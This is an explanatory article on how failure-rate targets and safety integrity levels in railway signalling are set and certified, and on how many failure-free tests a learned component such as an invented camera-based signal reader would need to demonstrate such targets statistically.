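# Probabilistic failure-rate bounds for learned controllers in railway signalling and similar narrow domains

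## What does a failure-rate target mean in railway signalling?

Railway signalling is the equipment and operating rules that keep trains apart, hold them to a safe speed and stop them from running over points (the movable rails at a junction) that are set the wrong way. A failure can kill many people at once, so railways set numerical limits on how often each signalling function may fail dangerously. The strictest limits are around one dangerous failure in a hundred million to a billion hours. Engineers developed these limits for relays, processors and hand-written software. A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises signals in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data. The limits are hard to apply to it because no design document specifies what it will do with a given image. One way to assess it against them is to test it in the conditions where it will operate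 and use the results to calculate a statistical bound on how often it fails.

### How signalling works

A train often needs more distance to stop than the driver can see, and it cannot steer around obstacles. Signalling therefore gives a train permission to use a stretch of track before it gets there. Trackside equipment detects which sections of track hold a train. The interlocking, a logic system that controls points and signals together, accepts a request for a route only when the sections ahead are free, the points are locked in the right position and no conflicting route is in use. The signal at the entrance to the route can clear only when these conditions are met. If the interlocking loses contact with a set of points, the signal stays at stop, which is the safe state.

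A train receives permission to move through a lineside signal or by radio. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment sends each train a movement authority, which sets how far it may go, along with a description of the track. The on-board computer combines this with the train's own maximum speed and braking performance, calculates how fast the train may travel at each point, and intervenes if the train goes faster. Engineers call this train protection. The EU's technical specification for signalling, available on EUR-Lex, describes the ETCS functions. Many older national systems provide less complete protection, and some act only at particular places on the line.

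Automatic train operation is graded by how much of the driving it takes over. At grade 1 a driver drives under train protection. At grade 2 the system accelerates and brakes the train while a driver in the cab watches the line. At grade 3 the train has an attendant on board but no driver at the front, and at grade 4 it runs with no staff on board. From grade 3 upward nobody watches the track from the cab, so either fences and platform doors must keep the line clear or sensors must detect obstacles.

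### Hazards, tolerable rates and integrity levels

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. A train that has passed a stop signal is in a hazardous state even if the track beyond is empty. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest rate, per operating hour, at which a hazard may occur. For the hazard of a train exceeding the speed or distance limits given to ETCS, the EU specification on EUR-Lex sets a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour (one in a billion) for random failures of the on-board equipment, and another 10⁻⁹ per hour for those of the trackside equipment.

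The railway usually has to set the tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each hazard. Under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics (Dutch edition, NEN 2018), the organisation that runs the railway is responsible for the THRs. A list of hazards and their THRs marks where its work ends and the supplier's begins. The supplier then divides each THR among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard, and each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate. If one function alone causes the hazard, its share is the whole THR.

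That number determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required safety, each tied to a band of failure rates and a set of development methods. The bands below come from EN 50129. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation, at 8,760 hours per year.

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour and per function | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
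| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

One failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) is one in about 114,000 years. This rate applies to a single copy of the function and does not predict how long the equipment will last. If a thousand trains each run a copy continuously, the railway should expect one failure in about 114 years.

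*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4 functions and door management is SIL 3. If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is lower than the SIL table covers, EN 50129 requires the supplier either to split it into independent parts, each with its own target, or to build it to SIL 4 and add other technical or operational measures. Safety-related functions that can tolerate more than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour fall under a less demanding category called basic integrity.

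NEN states explicitly that a supplier does not achieve the SIL just by meeting the failure rate, or meet the rate just by following all the prescribed methods. A SIL also applies to a function in a particular application. According to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the railway industry, it is misleading to call a product "SIL 2", because the claim depends on the whole system around the product and on how the railway uses it.

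### Rates per hour and failures on demand

Some functions work all the time, and others act only when something calls on them. For the latter the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when called on once. If every failed demand creates the hazard, conversion is a multiplication:

hazard rate per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

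A function with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ produces 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour if it receives one demand an hour. On a dense metro with thirty demands an hour, the same equipment produces 3 × 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour, which is too high to meet a target in the SIL 2 band.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has separate tables for low-demand functions and for high-demand or continuous ones. It counts a function as low-demand if demands come no more than about once a year. A year is roughly 10⁴ hours, so the low-demand figures are 10⁴ times the hourly ones, and SIL 4 for a low-demand function means a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. EN 50129 gives only hourly rates. NEN gives as reasons that a single column leaves less ambiguity, that engineers can model any on-demand system as a continuous one, and that most modern signalling is continuous.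 This matters for learned components because test results for a perception network usually come as errors per image or per object. Converting these to an hourly failure rate requires knowing how many objects a train meets in an hour.

### The European design targets

EU law also sets two design targets for electrical, electronic and programmable systems across the railway. They are in Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method for risk assessment. A company proposing a change to the railway can justify a risk by following a code of practice, comparing it with an existing reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The design targets apply when the company estimates the risk explicitly.

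*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136*, which amended the 2013 text, bases the target on the accident that a failure could directly cause, meaning without any additional failure. For a catastrophic accident, typically one that affects a large number of people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure frequency of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For a critical accident, typically one that affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. The company must also control systematic failures through processes that match the target and record the conditions under which others can integrate the system safely.

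These are the strictest targets an authority can require for mutual recognition, under which one member state accepts what another has approved. But a state can still set a stricter target through a notified national rule if it needs to preserve its existing level of safety. A company may use a weaker target for a specific hazard if it can show that the existing level of safety will be maintained. These rules may change. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) presents the EU Agency for Railways' request for a mandate to revise this method and four others.

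The agency's guidance shows how much the class depends on how the equipment is used. Jovicic (2017), in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, puts points that lie undetected in the wrong position in the catastrophic class, since a train may derail on them at speed. A single door opening on a moving train is critical. Several doors opening at once is catastrophic on a train where passengers stand by the doors, but only critical on a long-distance train where they normally sit. The same door controller could be used in both trains, with targets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

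A weaker target is also possible where a barrier can stop the failure from causing an accident. In the regulation, a barrier is a risk control measure outside the system under assessment. The company must demonstrate that the system and barrier together give the same level of safety. Under Jovicic's conditions, the barrier must be suitably independent of the system and should normally be present at all times. An action by a driver or other operator counts only if it is in a documented procedure, so the expectation that an alert driver would probably notice the failure does not count.

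### Random and systematic failure

The ETCS figure of 10⁻⁹ covers only random failures. A random failure has a physical cause, such as wear, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions do, even if no part has broken. Abbott Risk Consulting classes all software failures as systematic.

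EN 50129 treats systematic failures as infeasible to quantify, so its failure-rate calculation covers only random hardware faults. Suppliers address systematic failures through the development methods specified for each SIL. A supplier who has followed those methods need not consider systematic failures again when demonstrating the rate. At SIL 4, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore describes the hardware. Confidence in the program rests on how it was developed, not on a measured failure rate.

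The failures of a trained network with fixed weights are almost all systematic, because the same image produces the same output each time. But the images vary, and conditions such as low sun, a dirty lens or a signal half hidden by a branch each occur with some frequency. If the network fails on a certain set of images, engineers can use testing to estimate the probability that the next signal produces an image from that set. This probability depends as much on the operational profile, meaning the probability of each condition in service, as on the network. The same network may therefore have a higher failure rate on a line with older and dimmer signals.

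A statistical bound on a learned component therefore puts a number on systematic failures, which EN 50129 does not quantify. Doing so seems reasonable where the operational profile is known and stable. But the bound is a different kind of evidence from that behind the SIL table, and an assessor would have good grounds for refusing to derive a SIL directly from it.

### The true rate and the bound

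Within a given operational profile, a fixed component has an unknown true failure rate. Tests give an upper bound on that rate. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure whose result falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many uses, though people often misread it as the probability that this particular component's failure rate is below its bound.

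A network that misses one stop signal in a thousand will get through a hundred independent tests without a miss about nine times in ten, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence for a rate below one in a thousand. The bound from such a short trial would be far above the true rate, and only more testing can lower it. Two identical networks can have very different bounds just because one team tested for longer. The 2015 regulation requires the company to have "demonstrated" the frequency but sets no confidence level, so the 95% is a statistical convention that the parties have to agree on.

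### Where a learned component can sit

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the railway industry currently uses AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. A learned component could go in three places in or around signalling, which differ in how completely anyone can specify what counts as safe.

Traffic and routing decisions determine which train goes first and on which track. For these decisions, there is a complete written specification of safe behaviour. The relevant facts are discrete (which sections hold a train, the position of the points, which routes are set), and signalling engineers list the conditions that must be met before a train may enter each route. The interlocking enforces these conditions whatever a dispatcher or a program requests, so a bad learned dispatcher would mainly cause delays. Abbott Risk Consulting notes that most control-centre functions rely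 on the interlocking for safety, with exceptions such as the command that returns a signal to stop in an emergency.

Driving is only partly specified. The speed limit and the end of the movement authority are exact, and train protection supervises both. Whether a brake command will stop the train in time depends on the load and on whether the rails are wet or covered in leaves. Engineers have models and margins for these conditions but no complete description of them. Most of automatic driving has no SIL. Abbott Risk Consulting assigns a SIL only to the safety functions within it, such as door control and protection against rolling.

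Perception has no complete specification, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a stop signal or a person on the track looks like in every light and weather. Training on examples takes the place of the missing definition. The dangerous error is a missed detection, where an object or stop signal is present but not reported.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the rates in the SIL table. At one decision an hour, 99% accuracy means an error every hundred hours, which is 100,000 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The comparison is rough because accuracy counts false alarms as well as misses, and because a camera takes many pictures of each signal as the train approaches. A handful of pictures would be enough to meet the target if their errors were independent, but low sun that spoils one picture usually spoils the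 next.

### An invented example: the signal reader

The signal reader is a camera-based network at the front of a train that recognises lineside stop signals. Its weights stay fixed in service. The reader may miss at most one stop signal in ten million, a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷. Because each train meets one stop signal per hour of running, this is equivalent to a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, at the strict end of the SIL 2 band. A false report of a stop signal halts the train needlessly but does not cause the hazard.

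The fleet has 100 trains that each run 20 hours a day. Together they meet 2,000 stop signals a day, or 730,000 a year, so they take about 14 years to meet ten million. A reader exactly at its limit would miss one stop signal about every 14 years across the fleet, or about every 1,370 years on a single train.

The reader would not meet the European design targets on its own. A train that runs past a stop signal can hit another train, which counts as a catastrophic accident, and the target for a failure that leads directly to such an accident is 10⁻⁹. The reader's limit is a hundred times weaker. It equals the target for critical accidents, a class that does not include collisions between passenger trains. The limit is defensible only if another safeguard backs up the reader, such as train protection that stops the train in at least 99 of every 100 cases where the reader has missed a signal.

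Systematic failures can also cluster, which the average of one miss in 14 years doesn't show. All 100 trains carry the same network. If it misses a particular signal when the evening sun is directly behind that signal, the next train to arrive in the same light will probably miss it too, and so will trains on the following evenings until someone notices. One fleet could have isolated misses years apart, while another with the same long-run rate could have none for forty years and then three in a week.

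## How is conventional signalling software certified against such a target?

Conventional signalling software can fail in clusters too, because every copy of a program contains the same faults. Railways still certify it for the strictest targets based on how it was developed, usually without measuring how often it fails.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, divides the certification process among several standards. EN 50126 covers how safety requirements are derived for the whole system. EN 50129 covers the electronics and the safety case, which is the documented demonstration that a product meets its safety requirements. A new edition, CENELEC's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), mainly changes the provisions on qualification tests, tools and cybersecurity, and countries have until May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it. For software, suppliers long followed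 EN 50128. Its successor is EN 50716, published in Norway as CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023), and the deadline for withdrawing standards that conflict with it passed in October 2026.

### From a hazard to a SIL

For example, an interlocking might protect a station junction. One of its functions keeps the entrance signal at stop until the points ahead have locked in position. The rates in this example are invented.

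The engineers define the system and its boundary, then look for hazards using lists from earlier projects and group sessions meant to find new ones. One hazard they find is a proceed signal over unlocked points. They record each hazard in the hazard log, along with the decisions made about it and progress towards solving it.

The railway then sets the tolerable hazard rate (THR). *Railway applications*, a CENELEC guidance report on allocating safety integrity requirements, describes several ways to do this. The French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Another method, MEM, compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

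Suppose the railway arrives at a THR of 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The failure of any one of three electronic functions can cause the hazard: detecting the position of the points, working out whether the signal may clear, and switching the signal lamps. The supplier gives each function a third of the THR, 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which falls in the SIL 4 band. The lock on the points is mechanical and gets no SIL, because the Norwegian edition of EN 50126-2 (NEK, 2017) allows SILs only for electronic functions.

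### The hardware calculation

The supplier now has to show that random faults will make the signal-clearing function fail dangerously at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. A common design runs the logic on two processors and compares their outputs. If they disagree, the equipment puts the signal to stop. A dangerous output then requires the second processor to fail in the same way before the equipment has detected the first failure and reacted. If each processor fails dangerously λ times an hour, the failures are independent, and detection and reaction take T hours, then

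rate of dangerous double failures ≈ 2 × λ² × T

If each processor fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵) and T is a generous one hour, the result is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is one-fifteenth of the maximum allowed.

This calculation does not include the program. If both processors run the same program and its rule for clearing the signal is faulty, both will produce the same wrong output and the comparison will not detect the fault.

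### What the SIL requires of the software

The software takes its SIL from the function it performs. For each level, CENELEC tables rate development techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. A supplier who omits a highly recommended technique must record the reason for using an alternative, unless they have chosen one of the approved combinations.

For software architecture at SIL 4, one approved combination of techniques includes defensive programming (the program checks its own data for implausible values), fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and diverse programming, in which different versions of a program do the same job. The supplier must test individual components by running them and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The supplier must also either analyse the code without running it or prove formally that it meets its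 specification. Throughout the process, engineers record which parts of the design, code and tests correspond to each requirement. In the junction example, they would link the rule about locked points to the lines of code that implement it and to tests in which the points lose their lock.

The people who check the software must be independent of those who write it. The validator, who decides whether the software is fit for release, must not be its designer or programmer, and at SIL 3 and 4 must not report to the project manager.

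The required techniques are identical for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A team may therefore develop software for a function with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour exactly as it would for one with a limit almost a hundred times higher, just under 10⁻⁷. So the software's SIL cannot be a measurement of its failure rate. The validation plan may include statistical testing, and existing software can be qualified statistically by established methods, but a supplier can reach SIL 4 without either.

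### Machine learning in the software standard

CENELEC marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "Not Recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. A supplier can still use a technique with this mark but must record the reasons, and an assessor may accept them.

The objection is that training breaks the chain from requirement to code. Nobody can point to the weights in the signal reader that recognise a stop signal in low sun, as an engineer can point to the code that checks the points. CENELEC lists four problems that it does not yet expect existing techniques, or those under development, to solve:

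- The training data may leave out situations that occur in service.
- Engineers cannot analyse the trained structure, so they do not know how much of its behaviour the tests cover.
- They also cannot readily check that it has learned the intended function.
- Small changes to an image can completely change the result, partly because the network learns correlations and not causes.

A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), keeps all four and adds no technical requirements. It clarifies that the "Not Recommended" mark applies to functions that run in service, not to tools that help engineers write or test software. A supplier of a learned component therefore lacks an approved set of development methods, the usual substitute for a measured failure rate.

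### Assessment and the safety case

From SIL 1 upward, an assessor judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The assessor can work for the supplier, the customer or a third party, but must be organisationally independent of the project team. If the supplier has used an approved combination of techniques, the assessor must accept that choice and checks only that the team applied the techniques correctly.

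The safety case then brings together the evidence of quality and safety management, the hardware calculation, the software assessment and the conditions under which the product is safe to use. Suppliers usually build it in layers, with one safety case for the interlocking as a generic product, another for its adaptation to a country's signalling rules, and a third for its installation at a particular station. Other railways can then accept the generic layers without repeating the whole assessment.

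Abbott Risk Consulting notes that a SIL describes the engineering effort, not the safety performance achieved. A system developed to SIL 2 may perform as well as expected of SIL 4, and vice versa.

### Civil aviation

Civil aviation has equally strict targets, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for flight-critical control, but its software guidance sets no failure probability for the program. The committee that wrote the 1992 guidance, DO-178B, tried to develop numerical requirements for errors remaining after verification, but concluded that the available methods could not give results with the confidence required (quoted in Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). The guidance instead sorts software into levels by the severity of a failure's effects, and sets more demanding development and verification objectives for the higher levels. DO-178C, which replaced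 it in 2011, takes the same approach.

Leaving software out of the arithmetic can lead analysts to improve the wrong component. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) gives the example of a program backed up by a mechanical part that fails with probability 10⁻². A third component, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵, can bring down the system on its own. Analysts often assign the program an implausibly small failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third component look like the one to improve. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the third component's failure probability.

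Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, thinks engineers can sometimes do better, because some control programs have so few possible inputs that a modest computer could test every combination within a day. But such methods do not suit all software, so he thinks a standard is unlikely to require them.

### Does rigorous development imply a failure rate?

EN 50129 shows failure rates and SILs side by side, and many engineers take this to mean that SIL 4 software will fail dangerously about once in 10⁸ to 10⁹ hours. According to Short's *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a paper for the 2019 ASPECT signalling conference, this link began as the opinion of the experts who wrote the standards, when there was far too little test or service data to check it. CENELEC concedes that nobody can yet prove a safety program of any real complexity to be free of faults, but in practice certification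 treats rigorous development as sufficient.

Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, argues that systematic failures need probabilities. A software fault causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, but nobody knows when that will next happen. He agrees that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Few records exist of how software from a given development process performed in service. Even a good record would give only the average for that process, and the next program could be much worse.

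Ladkin (2005) writes in *Taking Software Seriously* that nobody has ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between adherence to a development-process model and the quality of the product. His example is the Capability Maturity Model, a general scheme for rating how organisations manage software work, so his point applies less directly to CENELEC's tables of specific techniques. But he also gives figures for some of the most careful software development on record, by the British company Praxis. A helicopter landing system of 27,000 lines had 0.22 defects per thousand lines, or about six in total, and a smart-card project of 100,000 lines had 0.04 per thousand, or four in total.

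A defect count does not give a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. That rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a single dangerous fault of this kind would put a function outside the SIL 4 band. Signalling equipment is designed to fail to a safe state, so many faults would only stop trains. But a team could follow every prescribed method and still leave a dangerous fault this rare in the program, with little chance of finding it in testing.

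Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that a test campaign of practical length cannot justify confidence in such low failure rates unless the assessor was already about that confident before the tests. Ladkin concludes that suppliers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates.

The critics seem right that a SIL does not establish a failure rate, but that doesn't mean the software is unsafe. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. He points out that the service records of recent airliners confirmed earlier claims about them, while equally competent engineers got it wrong with the Ariane 5 rocket.

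### An estimate from equipment in service

Short, a retired signalling engineer, tried to check whether SIL 4 equipment had achieved its target rate. He found usable population figures for only five types of equipment, mostly in manufacturers' data sheets.

| Equipment | Units | Estimated operating hours |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
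| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014 | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |

Where data were missing, Short assumed that the number of interlockings of each type grew steadily up to the date of the source and that no more were installed afterwards. He counted only a third of the on-board hours, because trains do not run all day and the figures were for vehicles under contract. He derived the L90 figure from 20,000 signals, assuming 50 per interlocking. Some of the interlockings are older than the standards, but he argues that the standards were mostly a record of existing good practice.

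The total is 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, or about 81,000 years of operation. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment and reasoned that the public would have heard of one. To avoid an estimate of zero, he assumed one accident, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, and he treats this as a reasonable upper bound. But at that rate there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents, so the confidence in the bound is only about 63%. An upper bound at 95% confidence would be about three times higher, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

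SIL targets limit unsafe failures, most of which do not end in an accident. Short knew first-hand of "two or three" such failures but found almost no published data, so he estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from another kind of event. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, trains passed stop signals in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted over the whole period, or about one per 500 events. Allowing for 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he arrived at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

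This does not mean that SIL 4 equipment performs no better than SIL 2, because the numerator is an assumed accident and any additional accident-free hours would lower the result. Short could not count all the equipment, but he calculates that if there were twice as many interlockings, each with 25 remote control units and 25 axle counters (trackside devices that detect trains), the estimate would fall to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this speculation. The borrowed ratio is also uncertain. A driver who passes a stop signal by mistake may already be braking, whereas one who sees a false proceed signal has no reason to slow down. False proceed signals may therefore lead to accidents more often, in which case Short's estimate of unsafe failures is too high.

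The study's rates combine failures from worn components, hardware design errors and program faults, so any valid limit on the total also limits the software's part, but the data cannot show how large that part is. The rates also pool several products and many software versions, so the average could hide a poor version. Short cites a 1996 analysis of US aviation databases that suggests rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, but he notes that such studies are hard to find. Railway suppliers and operators keep failure records that might separate the causes, but he does not expect them to publish these records.

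## How many failure-free tests does a given bound require?

Short used accident-free hours to calculate an upper bound on the accident rate. The same calculation applies to tests of a single component, and we can also use it to work out in advance how long to test. It is simplest when the component passes every test.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. It gets through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks δ, the largest acceptable chance that a component exactly at its limit will pass the whole test. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and for 99% it is 0.01. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for n gives

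n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

A component whose failure rate exceeds the limit is even less likely to pass. For a limit of one failure in a thousand, the rule requires 2,995 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n is close to ln(1/δ)/p. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the number of tests at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the limit.

Some functions work continuously, and for these the tester counts hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, start from a program that processes K inputs an hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failure is (1 − p) to the power KT, which is very close to e^(−KpT). The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, λ. Setting e^(−λT) equal to δ gives

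T = ln(1/δ) / λ

One table serves for both rules, because even at 10⁻³ they differ by only one or two tests.

| Limit, per demand or per hour | Failure-free demands or hours, 95% | Failure-free demands or hours, 99% | Time for one unit running continuously, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
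| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence costs about half as much testing again. A limit ten times stricter costs ten times as much.

### When the test finds failures

A component that fails during the test may still meet its limit, but it needs a longer record to show it. The upper bound is now the rate at which the component would have had k failures or fewer with probability δ, where k is the number observed. For k failures in T hours, the tester solves

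e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ/k!) = δ

and divides x by T. For demands, the exact bound (statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the value of p at which the binomial probability of k or fewer failures in n demands equals δ. At the small probabilities that matter here, the two calculations give nearly the same answer.

| Failures observed | x at 95% | x at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
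| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 20.14 |

One failure therefore raises the requirement at 95% from 3.0/λ to 4.7/λ, which is 58% more testing.

The tester should decide when to stop before testing begins. Suppose a team plans to stop after 3.0/λ hours if nothing fails, but after a single failure decides to continue to 4.7/λ. A component whose failure rate is exactly λ then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops, and they estimate that these need only modestly more tests.

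### The signal reader's test

The signal reader may miss at most one stop signal in ten million. Showing this at 95% confidence requires about 30 million stop signals without a miss. The fleet encounters 730,000 a year, so the test would take 41 years; a single train would need about 4,100 years. The fleet would need 63 years at 99% confidence, or 65 years at 95% confidence with one miss allowed. After one year without a miss across the fleet, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 41 times the limit.

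A reader that misses exactly one signal in ten million, and so just meets its limit, would on average miss three of the 30 million test signals and would pass the test only one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, its miss rate would have to be about 28 times lower, or one in roughly 280 million signals. A supplier planning such a test must either build in a large margin or plan for some failures and a longer test.

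### Testing for aviation targets

Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case, a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. On average, a single copy would run for 1,141,550 years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

In an appendix, Butler and Finelli design a test in which the tester waits for a set number of failures and judges the system by how long they took to appear. The test has a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target and a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. One failure is too few for a reliable verdict, so the tester has to wait for three, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system. The zero-failure rule at 95% confidence happens to give the same duration. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish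 rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour for life-critical real-time software.

Their argument is weaker for systems that receive few demands. If a test takes a tenth of a second per input and the system processes ten inputs a second, the flight target requires 1.14 million years of testing. At one input an hour it requires 32 years, and at one a month only 16 days. Butler and Finelli think this helps little in flight control, where the rate of inputs is fixed and high. They also warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer takes time too.

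The signal reader has one demand an hour. A computer that could replay each approach to a signal in a tenth of a second would get through 30 million in 35 days. But testers would still have to either simulate those 30 million approaches or collect them over the same 41 years of fleet running.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a system is likely to keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior (a weight for each possible failure rate) and updates it using the evidence.

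Their prior gives every failure rate from zero upward the same weight. A rate λ would produce t₀ failure-free hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after the test the weight on each rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all rates gives

probability of t more failure-free hours = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure when t equals t₀. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. An even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of observation.

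The result depends on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini concede is rather unrealistic. Under this prior, a rate between five and six failures an hour is as plausible as one between zero and one, and the total weight is infinite. They chose it because another common prior for expressing ignorance, which gives more weight to low rates, yields no usable prediction when the test has found no failures. An observer with good evidence that the rate is low could make a stronger claim from the same hours of testing.

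The flat prior also reproduces the zero-failure rule. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability that λ is at most 3.0/t₀ is 95%. Anyone who accepts this prior can therefore treat the 95% as a probability about this particular component's failure rate, an interpretation that the ordinary confidence bound does not support.

### Operating hours for each SIL

Suppliers sometimes want to use the same arithmetic on software already in service, which engineers call a proven-in-use argument. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, part of the general safety standard, has a table of the amounts of failure-free operation required. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it. The table uses the strict end of each SIL band. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the lax end, so his figures are ten times lower.

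| SIL | Hours at 95%, lax end of band (Ladkin) | Hours at 95%, strict end of band (Annex D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

At 99% confidence, Annex D requires 4.6 × 10⁹ hours for SIL 4. Daniels and Tudor print its 99% figure for SIL 1 as 4.6 × 10⁵ hours, which must be a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶ because it is lower than the 95% figure. For functions that rarely receive a demand, the annex requires from 300 failure-free demands at SIL 1 to 300,000 at SIL 4, at 95% confidence.

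Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether operating experience could replace analysis of a learned model. They give minimums of 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These differ by a factor of a hundred, when they should differ by a thousand, because the SIL 1 figure comes from the strict end of its failure-rate band and the SIL 4 figure from the lax end. Their earlier paper, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), used 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1, which matches the lax end. The inconsistency does not affect their conclusion that such hours are hard to accumulate and that someone has to analyse the model anyway.

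Calculating the hours from the function's own target would be safer than calculating them from its SIL. The signal-clearing function at the invented junction is SIL 4 and has a target of at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Demonstrating that target at 95% confidence requires 10⁹ failure-free hours, more than three times the figure for the least strict end of the SIL 4 band.

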